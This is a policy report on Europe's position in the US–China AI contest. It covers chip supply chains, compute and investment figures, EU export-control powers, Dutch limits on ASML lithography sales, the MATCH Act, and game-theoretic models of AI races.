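# The EU, China and Russia in the contest over advanced AI

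## What Europe has, what it lacks and who decides

The European Union has 27 member states, a large economy and a small AI industry. Most of the leading AI systems come from the United States, and most of the others from China. Since about 2017, governments have come to treat AI as a source of military and economic power, and the EU has had to decide what to sell to China, what to buy from it, and how far to follow American restrictions on both. Since 2019, the EU has officially described China as a partner, a competitor and a "systemic rival", meaning a promoter of a different model of government. Its relationship with Russia is simpler. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU has tried to stop advanced technology from reaching Russia.

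Europe's options for responding depend on its place in the AI supply chain and on which of its many authorities has the power to act.

### From minerals to models

An AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data. Training and running it takes compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips working together in data centres. No country controls the whole supply chain for those chips.

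The sequence starts with materials. In *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine its Own Chip Strategy*, the Brussels journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports that China dominates several of them, though European firms also sell specialist materials.

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calls ASML the most critical of the chokepoints over which Europe has influence. ASML relies on German firms, including Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF, and the Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* lists these three as past targets of American pressure. ASML also depends on Chinese buyers, who accounted for 33% of its sales in 2025 although they can get only its older deep ultraviolet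 (DUV) machines.

Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, use those machines, but Europe has little foundry capacity. Taiwan makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Europe produces fewer than 10% of the world's chips of all kinds, in part because most European demand comes from carmakers and industrial firms, which do not need cutting-edge chips. When Intel cancelled a planned advanced factory in Magdeburg in July 2025, its chief executive cited a lack of committed buyers.

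China has its own foundries but no EUV machines. Its factories have to make advanced chips by printing the pattern in several passes on DUV equipment, which spoils more of the output and raises the cost of each chip. In his testimony to a US congressional committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) called this China's primary bottleneck in the near term.

Other factories then package and test the chips. The EU has 4% of that market.

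Most AI chip designs come from the United States. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Much AI software also runs on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, so a customer who wants to leave Nvidia has to change software as well as chips. China's main alternative is Huawei. Chan told the committee that Chinese designs took nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, but the research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

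Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that all the major AI data centres reported across Europe together appeared to have less computing power than a single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic. Europe is building more data centres, with American chips. The think tank CEPS estimates that each public "gigafactory" the EU plans will need at least 100,000 advanced processors, and Soares expects almost all of them to be Nvidia's. Some of the largest private sites will also have American tenants. One at Sines, in Portugal, is to hold more than 66,000 Nvidia processors for Microsoft.

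Models come at the end of the chain. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the top American models are closed, and their makers sell access to them, while many of the top Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025 includes 50 from American organisations, 30 from Chinese ones and 2 from European ones. Its curators choose the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count. Stanford HAI credits one of the two European models to Britain and the other to France, which leaves the EU with one.

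### Compute, money and capability in late 2026

In European debate, Europe is often said to have about 5% of the world's compute and the United States about 75%, but sources differ on what these figures measure. In October 2026, Andrea Renda of CEPS gave them in AFP's *L'UE veut s'inspirer de l'Irlande pour accélérer dans la course à l'IA* as shares of the capacity of all data centres, with China at 15%. Deutsche Welle, as relayed in UA.News' *Dublin declaration on developing sovereign AI in the EU presented*, gave the 5% and 75% as shares of AI computing capacity, which is a different quantity because many data centres only store files and serve websites.

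Deutsche Welle's wording is probably the right one. The American and Chinese numbers match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which adds up the performance of known AI supercomputers by the country they are in. If the figures do come from that paper, they date from early 2025 and record where the machines are rather than who uses them, and a firm in Berlin can rent a cluster in Texas.

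Newer estimates use other methods and give fairly similar results. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The *Compute Forecast* from the scenario project Europe 2031 assumes that Europe has a share of roughly 5%, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. It lists every AI data centre of ten megawatts or more that the project found in company announcements, press reports and existing databases, and predicts that Europe will have around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year. The list includes Norway and Britain, so the EU's own share must be smaller.

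The choice of unit matters most for China, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11% when measured by power, but only about 5% when measured by the work the chips can do. On the second measure China and Europe are about level, though Epoch AI's figure of 10% is a reason for caution. Secrecy adds to the doubt, and economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for China as a lower bound.

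The American lead is larger in private investment. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, $20.9 billion into European ones (including $5.9 billion in Britain) and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones. Stanford HAI takes these numbers from a database of private funding rounds, such as venture capital, for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The count leaves out state money. Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, so Europe's apparent lead over China may well come from this omission. The count also leaves out what large companies spend from their own budgets. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, while Alibaba, one of China's largest, planned $53 billion over three years. For comparison, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission,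 said Europe needs at least €500 billion of investment in "technological sovereignty", according to AFP's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026).

Russia is not among the fifteen countries with the most private AI investment, a list that ends with Sweden at just under $1 billion. Russia matters to Europe's AI policy because of the war, and hardly at all as a developer of AI models.

It is harder to establish how far Chinese models trail American ones. Most testers measure the gap by how long ago an American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, which combines many tests in one index, finds that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, never falling below four or exceeding fourteen, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best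 Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. The center also described the gap as widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that an independent index showed it holding steady. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for the leading Chinese open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

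By late November, estimates of China's lag ran as high as nine months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which averages a wide range of tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A month earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at only 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That figure compares scores on a single benchmark, LiveBench (81.1 for DeepSeek, 83.4 for Anthropic), and predates Fable 5.2. A two-point difference on one test can hide a lag of many months on others. The broader indices are a better guide, and they point to a lag of half a year or somewhat more.

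Deutsche Welle considers Mistral, in Paris, the only European developer that comes close to the leading laboratories. Mistral too is building on Nvidia's chips.

### Who holds which power

Power in the EU is divided between its shared institutions and its member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and conducts trade policy. National ministers meet in the Council, which passes most laws together with the elected Parliament, including the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Each member state remains responsible for its own national security.

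An export control is a rule that forbids a sale abroad, or requires a licence for it, on security grounds. Most such rules concern dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 contains a common list of these goods, which every member state must control, while national authorities grant or refuse each licence. The Commission updates the list, but according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), it may add only items that the member states have already agreed internationally to control, and Parliament and the Council each have at least two months to object. The latest version took effect on 20 November 2026, with new entries for data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment.

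Member states can go further than the list. Some require a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter has grounds to suspect they are meant for a use such as a weapons programme. These rules vary by country (European Commission, 2026). Belgium, for example, has adopted such a rule only in part.

The EU sets trade policy for all 27 member states. The Commission negotiates tariffs and trade agreements on instructions from the Council, and no member may make its own tariff deal with Beijing or Washington. Sanctions, which are penalties or trade bans imposed on a state, company or person for its conduct, need the agreement of all 27 governments, so any one government can block them. Once in force, they bind every company in the EU, and national authorities enforce them.

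National licensing lets a foreign power put pressure on one government at a time. Bruegel argues that controls at EU level would spread the burden and make any single state less exposed. It also concedes the main objection, that national intelligence services hold the necessary information and national officials know the companies. Its compromise would leave the decision with each state but add shared information, consultation and a Commission opinion on cross-border cases, much as the EU already does when foreign investors buy European companies. It is unclear whether governments would accept even that. In June 2026 the European Commission opened a general evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation.

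### A Dutch machine for a Chinese factory

If a chip factory in Shanghai orders a DUV machine from ASML, ASML first checks whether the model is on the EU's common list or falls under the Netherlands' own rules, which have covered some DUV machines since 2023. If so, it asks the Dutch government for a licence. Officials in The Hague consider the machine, the buyer and the likely use. The government prefers such case-by-case decisions to blanket bans, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Commission has no vote on the licence, and neither does Germany, although the German company Zeiss made the optics. Dutch customs officers check the paperwork when the machine leaves the country.

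Other authorities would be involved only in certain cases. If the EU had banned sales to this factory, for example because it supplied the Russian army, the Dutch government could not license the order. That ban would have needed the consent of all 27 member governments. If China responded to a Dutch refusal with tariffs on European goods, the Commission would handle the dispute.

The United States may also claim a say. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, and a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would apply that rule to ASML's machines if the Netherlands did not match American limits within 150 days. The Dutch government replied that export controls must remain a national decision. Yet on 30 November 2026 its trade minister said after a meeting with EU colleagues that they agreed the bill was a "European problem",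 according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, objected to the Americans on behalf of all 27 states, although he could not have issued or refused the export licence himself.

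## How AI came to be seen as a race, 2017 to 2021

Governments argue over who may buy Dutch lithography machines because they think it matters which country leads in AI. In July 2017 the Chinese government made leadership in AI a national goal. Six weeks later Vladimir Putin spoke to Russian schoolchildren about leadership in AI, and the European Commission published its own AI strategy in April 2018.

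### National plans and a school lesson

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the country's plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says it wants to build a "first-mover advantage". It aimed for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and for some of it to lead the world by 2025. By 2030, China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

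The council also admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and key equipment. American and Dutch export controls later targeted the gaps in chips and equipment. Much of the plan deals with domestic problems, such as an ageing population and slower growth. It also set a 2025 target for the first AI laws and a system of safety assessment. Some readers have since seen the plan as the start of a race, and others as an industrial policy.

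On 1 September 2017, in an online lesson to open the school year, Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) put the expected audience at more than a million. Some news outlets took the remark as a statement of Russian ambition. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, pointed out that Putin had also called a monopoly strongly undesirable and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it came to lead, which it has not come close to doing.

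In October 2017, EU leaders asked for a European approach to AI that combined "a sense of urgency" with high standards of data protection and ethics. The European Commission responded in 2018 with *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which described "fierce global competition" and cited China's target for 2030. It also compared private investment in 2016, which was €2.4 to 3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5 to 9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America. The Commission wanted public and private investment in the EU to rise from €4 to 5 billion a year to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and to stay above that level for the following decade. It warned that the EU might otherwise become "a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere".

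By those figures, North America invested roughly four to eight times as much as Europe in 2016. In 2025, by Stanford HAI's figures, the United States alone invested nearly fourteen times as much as Europe. The two counts use different methods, but the gap has almost certainly widened.

The Commission thought Europe would need more than spending to catch up. It argued that European values and rules would win people's trust, which would give European companies an edge. A follow-up plan in December 2018 called this a "human-centric approach" and aimed to make Europe the world's leading region for "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI". The EU thus accepted early on that there was a contest, but hoped leadership would be judged by ethics and security as well as technical strength.

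In the United States, the view of AI as a race prevailed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing that race to the publication of China's plan. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Tighter controls would matter to Europe because the Dutch company ASML makes such equipment.

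### From "systemic rival" to de-risking

The EU revised its view of China in the same years. *EU-China* (2019), a strategy paper issued on 12 March by the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief, gave China four labels. According to a summary by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, these were a cooperation partner where aims agree, a negotiating partner where interests need balancing, an economic competitor in technology and a systemic rival in its model of government. Officials usually merge the two kinds of partner into one. The competitor and rival labels were new, according to the South China Morning Post's *European Union calls for united trade and tech front against ‘rival’ China*.

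Each label applies to different policy areas, so a government can treat China as a partner on climate and a competitor on chips without departing from the common EU position. That has made the formula easy for 27 states to keep. The formula is less useful for AI, where one decision can fall under all the labels. A Chinese camera system, for example, may be a cheap product, a rival to a European one and a tool of state surveillance.

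The 2019 paper proposed ten actions, including a common approach to the security of 5G networks and closer screening of foreign investment. Relations then worsened. China imposed sanctions on members of the European Parliament in March 2021 and refused to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

In a speech in Brussels in March 2023, Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe should "de-risk" rather than decouple from China, meaning that it should reduce its dangerous dependence on China without ending trade. The G7 adopted the term in May, and the EU's national leaders endorsed it in June while still describing China as a partner, competitor and rival. The EU's economic security strategy, published the same month, listed four risks: broken supply chains, attacks on infrastructure, leaks of technology, and foreign governments using trade dependence to coerce. In October the Commission named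 AI as one of four technologies to assess first, along with advanced chips, quantum technology and biotechnology.

De-risking requires Europe to know what would happen if a supplier stopped delivering, whether or not Europe is ahead of anyone. By that test, reliance on American chips is also a risk, although officials in 2023 mostly had China and Russia in mind.

### A mathematical model of a race

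The worry that a race makes the competitors careless predates these documents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expresses it in a short mathematical model. The competitors in the model are "teams", which could be companies or countries.

Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

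Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and write Δ for the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

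- It can stay behind. The leader then wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower.
- It can cut its own precautions to get in front. To win, it has to set its safety below *s* − Δ, so the victory is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ.

The follower gains from cutting its precautions only if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* exceeds 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula.

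Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win only with safety below 0.2, which is worse than the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it gets by staying behind, so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could win with safety just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, although neither team's capability has changed.

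This is the mildest result the assumptions allow. If both teams choose at the same time, any safety level from 0.2 to 0.4 is stable in the first example, because the leader cannot add precautions when the follower has already cut its own.

To study larger fields, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ. With a high ceiling, skill mostly decides the race. With a low one, cutting corners does. The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. For μ = 2 and the highest enmity, their formulas give these results:

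| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team, and that lead is likely to be small in a crowded field. The one exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble on safety and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

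More knowledge also tends to raise the risk, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. The risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know something. However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. According to the paper, secrecy can also stop rivals from building the trust they would need for an agreement.

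### Later models and a third power

The model leaves out repeated decisions and assumes that the harm from a disaster never exceeds the value of winning. Later researchers have changed both assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers choose in each of many rounds whether to take precautions or work faster without them. Only the careless developer bears the risk in that model, so it describes a failed product better than a disaster that crosses borders.

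Much of the recent argument is about whether states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing in those terms in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They reject that case, arguing that its supporters overestimate what the winner would gain and overlook how one country's racing leads others to race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing is also a reason not to race. If the first country to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals have reason to go to war before it succeeds.

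In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which the harm from losing control of AI can exceed the value of winning. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it less and are nearly level. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other to keep it, or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard tries to overtake. Pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's prize is smaller or when there is doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The researchers see little room for a stable pause at present, but they think it is growing as fear of losing control spreads.

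Secrecy has a different effect when competitors face each other repeatedly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance and share the risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain an understanding to go slower, because neither can see what the other is doing. This need not contradict the 2013 result, which concerns a single race, where not knowing that a rival is close removes a reason to gamble.

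Both of these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by arguing that very few countries have the computing power and talent needed for superintelligence. The 2013 model allows any number of teams, so the EU can be added as a third. If all teams' capabilities are known and the EU is well behind the second team, adding it does not change the leader's level of safety.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

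In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (February 2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They accepted that the language of a race reflected real changes, including competition for scarce researchers and China's stated ambitions.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a harder line in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He wrote that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he found the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. Many of the people who spread the story benefit from it through investments or lighter regulation. In his view, the race to AGI that did exist was mostly between American companies.

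Chinese policy gives this argument some support. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". It has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state-led drive for AGI would require. Several heads of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek's, say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it does not independently confirm his view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

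Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, explain how a false belief in a race could become true. One country invests because it fears falling behind, its rival sees the investment as a threat and responds, and the response seems to confirm the first country's fear. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

Governments also compete where nobody uses the word "race". Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions much of the American account of the race yet accepts that "the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine". China's State Council referred to a first-mover advantage in 2017, which counts against the view that the whole idea came from Silicon Valley. A country that stopped speaking of a race would still face a rival with advanced models, an army and plans for both.

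There is strong evidence of economic and military rivalry, but only weak evidence that the Chinese state is rushing towards a single finish line, and there may be no such line. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Yet Epoch AI's measurements show China behind throughout the period since 2023, which suggests that the leaders' advantage is temporary but they keep renewing it.

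Arbel and Tokson allow for exceptions. One is Europe's lead in EUV lithography, which has lasted for decades because it depends on factories, capital and unwritten skill. A larger exception would be AI that improves itself so fast that no rival could catch up. They predict that this is unlikely, since returns in technology usually diminish.

### Where the EU fits

Some assumptions of the 2013 model fit the EU well. The EU would suffer in a disaster no matter who caused it. If it lost the race, its payoff would be (1 − *e*)*s*, so it would benefit from every precaution the winner took, whether in California or in Hangzhou. It has little direct control over those precautions.

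The model's assumption of equal enmity towards every rival fits the EU badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the EU's enmity is 0.2 towards an American winner and 0.8 towards a Chinese one, and that the value of each outcome to the EU is the winner's safety multiplied by one minus the enmity. A Chinese winner with safety of 0.5 would be worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while an American winner with safety of only 0.2 would be worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the EU would prefer the more dangerous American project. How much the EU should care about safety and how much about who wins is a political judgement that the model takes as given.

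The assumption that capabilities are fixed also fits poorly, because Europe helps supply both leaders. Suppose Dutch export limits held China back and widened the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3. With enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the limits also raised enmity to 0.75, safety would remain at 0.4. Export controls therefore improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

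In the model, a team that is far enough behind gains nothing by cutting its precautions, because it would lose anyway, but people seem to act differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and those in front chose it less often. The pattern came from exploratory analysis, and the players were individuals rather than governments. If states behave the same way, Europe will face strong pressure to drop its safeguards even where doing so could not put it in front.

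"Middle power" may describe the EU better than "racer". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models where companies build them, but whose market, regional influence or rules affect how companies deploy them and what developers have to prove. The EU fits this definition unless Mistral counts as a frontier developer, and European governments disagree about whether to try to build frontier models.

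## Limits on what China may buy, 2019 to 2026

Few European governments can build frontier models, but the Dutch government can influence who does, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips. Since 2019 the government has kept ASML from selling its newest machines to China, and since 2023 it has required licences for many older ones. The United States pressed for both restrictions. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would go further.

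### How an older machine makes an advanced chip

A chip factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto it from a plate called a mask. Chemicals wash away part of the film, and the factory etches the pattern into the material underneath. It repeats this for dozens of layers. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the switches that do the computing, into the same space.

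The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. For evenly spaced lines, the narrowest line that a single exposure can print is

*width* = *k* × *λ* / *NA*

where *λ* is the wavelength, *NA* (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k* depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25.

The best DUV machines use laser light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). In a technique called immersion lithography, a layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises *NA* to 1.35. The limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so its limit is about 10 nanometres even with a lower *NA* of 0.33. Real machines come within a few nanometres of both limits.

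EUV light is much harder to make and steer. In ASML's machines, a laser from Trumpf hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors from Zeiss.

A factory without EUV can still get below 36 nanometres by splitting a dense pattern across several masks. With two masks, the first exposure prints every second line and the second fills the gaps, so the finished lines are twice as close together as a single exposure could print them. Each added exposure must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, uses more machine time and materials, and adds another chance of a defect.

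Losses compound with each pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip has ten critical layers and each pass succeeds 99% of the time. With one pass per layer, about 90% of chips come out right (0.99^10). With four passes per layer, about 67% do (0.99^40).

TSMC nevertheless used this method successfully for its first "7-nanometre" chips in 2018, before it moved to EUV (the number is a trade name for a generation of chips, not a measurement). China's largest foundry, SMIC, now uses the method with ASML's DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips this way.

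Only ASML sells EUV machines, and only ASML and Nikon, of Japan, sell immersion DUV machines for volume production of advanced chips. A government that wants to slow Chinese chipmaking therefore has very few companies to control, none of them American.

### From one blocked sale to a European list

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The government needed no new law because ASML already needed a licence. EUV machines were on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which dual-use goods to control.

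DUV immersion machines fell just outside that list, so Chinese chipmakers could keep buying them. The list covers machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. It calculates the smallest feature by multiplying the wavelength by 0.35 and dividing by the lens's numerical aperture. For an immersion machine, that gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or 50 nanometres, although factories had long used these machines to print finer lines.

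On 7 October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans, including those working for foreign companies, from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. One of the tests for a restricted chip was how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced that test with one based on computing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes this change and another, which added equipment for making chips below 16 nanometres to the restrictions, apparently to match new Dutch and Japanese limits.

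Washington needed Dutch and Japanese limits because an American ban alone would have shifted orders to ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. It could not get them through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus. Russia is a member and can veto any addition, and after invading Ukraine it had every reason to do so. The arrangement's founding document also says that it is not directed against any state, while the new limits were plainly aimed at China, which is not a member. The Biden administration instead negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan, and each government wrote its own rules.

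From September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines. Around the end of that year, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence. In September 2024 it extended the requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The United States had required American licences for some sales of those two models since updating its export controls in 2023, because they contained American parts. Under the Dutch rule, ASML applied in The Hague instead. This set a pattern in which Washington claimed control over a Dutch machine and the Dutch regained the decision by adopting much the same restriction.

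The Dutch government has since tried to get other EU members to align with its policy. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek business newspaper's account of reporting by Politico, attributes the government's difficulties to the EU's division of powers between Brussels and national governments. The Commission made some progress in September 2025 by adding chipmaking and chip-testing equipment, advanced chips and quantum computers to the EU's common list. Some Wassenaar members had blocked these controls there, so the Commission relied on EU governments' existing commitments to them. The update took effect that November and applies to exports to any country outside the EU, which makes it easier to defend as a general security measure.

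### Chips that China rents

By 2026, American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips anywhere in the world, but did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips in someone else's data centre. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud firms. He said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. The US Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was a service its export rules did not cover.

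The United States changed course on 16 November 2026. Under a new rule, anyone who sends advanced American chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The same limit applies to companies from Russia and about twenty other countries.

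The rule applies in Europe too. A public "gigafactory" with 100,000 such processors would exceed the limit by renting less than 1% of them to Chinese customers. The rule also covers chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre later begins to serve Chinese companies on this scale, its owner or operator needs American permission. Suppliers must find out who ultimately owns the centre's customers, and should treat missing answers as a warning sign. Operators with such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

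Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will judge applications case by case and that there is an exception for commercial recommendation systems, so the rule is not a ban. Its legal basis is uncertain. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that the department had earlier asked Congress for a new law to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

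The rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have let ten EU states buy American chips freely and capped sales to the other seventeen, so cancelling it removed an old grievance for some EU members.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act covers chipmaking machines. Republicans and Democrats introduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2026. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, supports it as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States used to tighten its own rules first and give the Dutch and Japanese time to follow, and the bill is meant to end that grace period.

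The text that reached the House on 2 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would work as follows:

- Within 60 days of the law's passage, American officials list the equipment that China cannot make in volume to the same standard, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The equipment list has to include every DUV immersion machine, however old or imprecise.
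- Officials then ask allied governments to ban sales of that equipment to all of China, and to refuse licences for selling or servicing almost anything at the listed factories.
- After 150 days, or up to 240 with a waiver, officials report whether the allies have complied.
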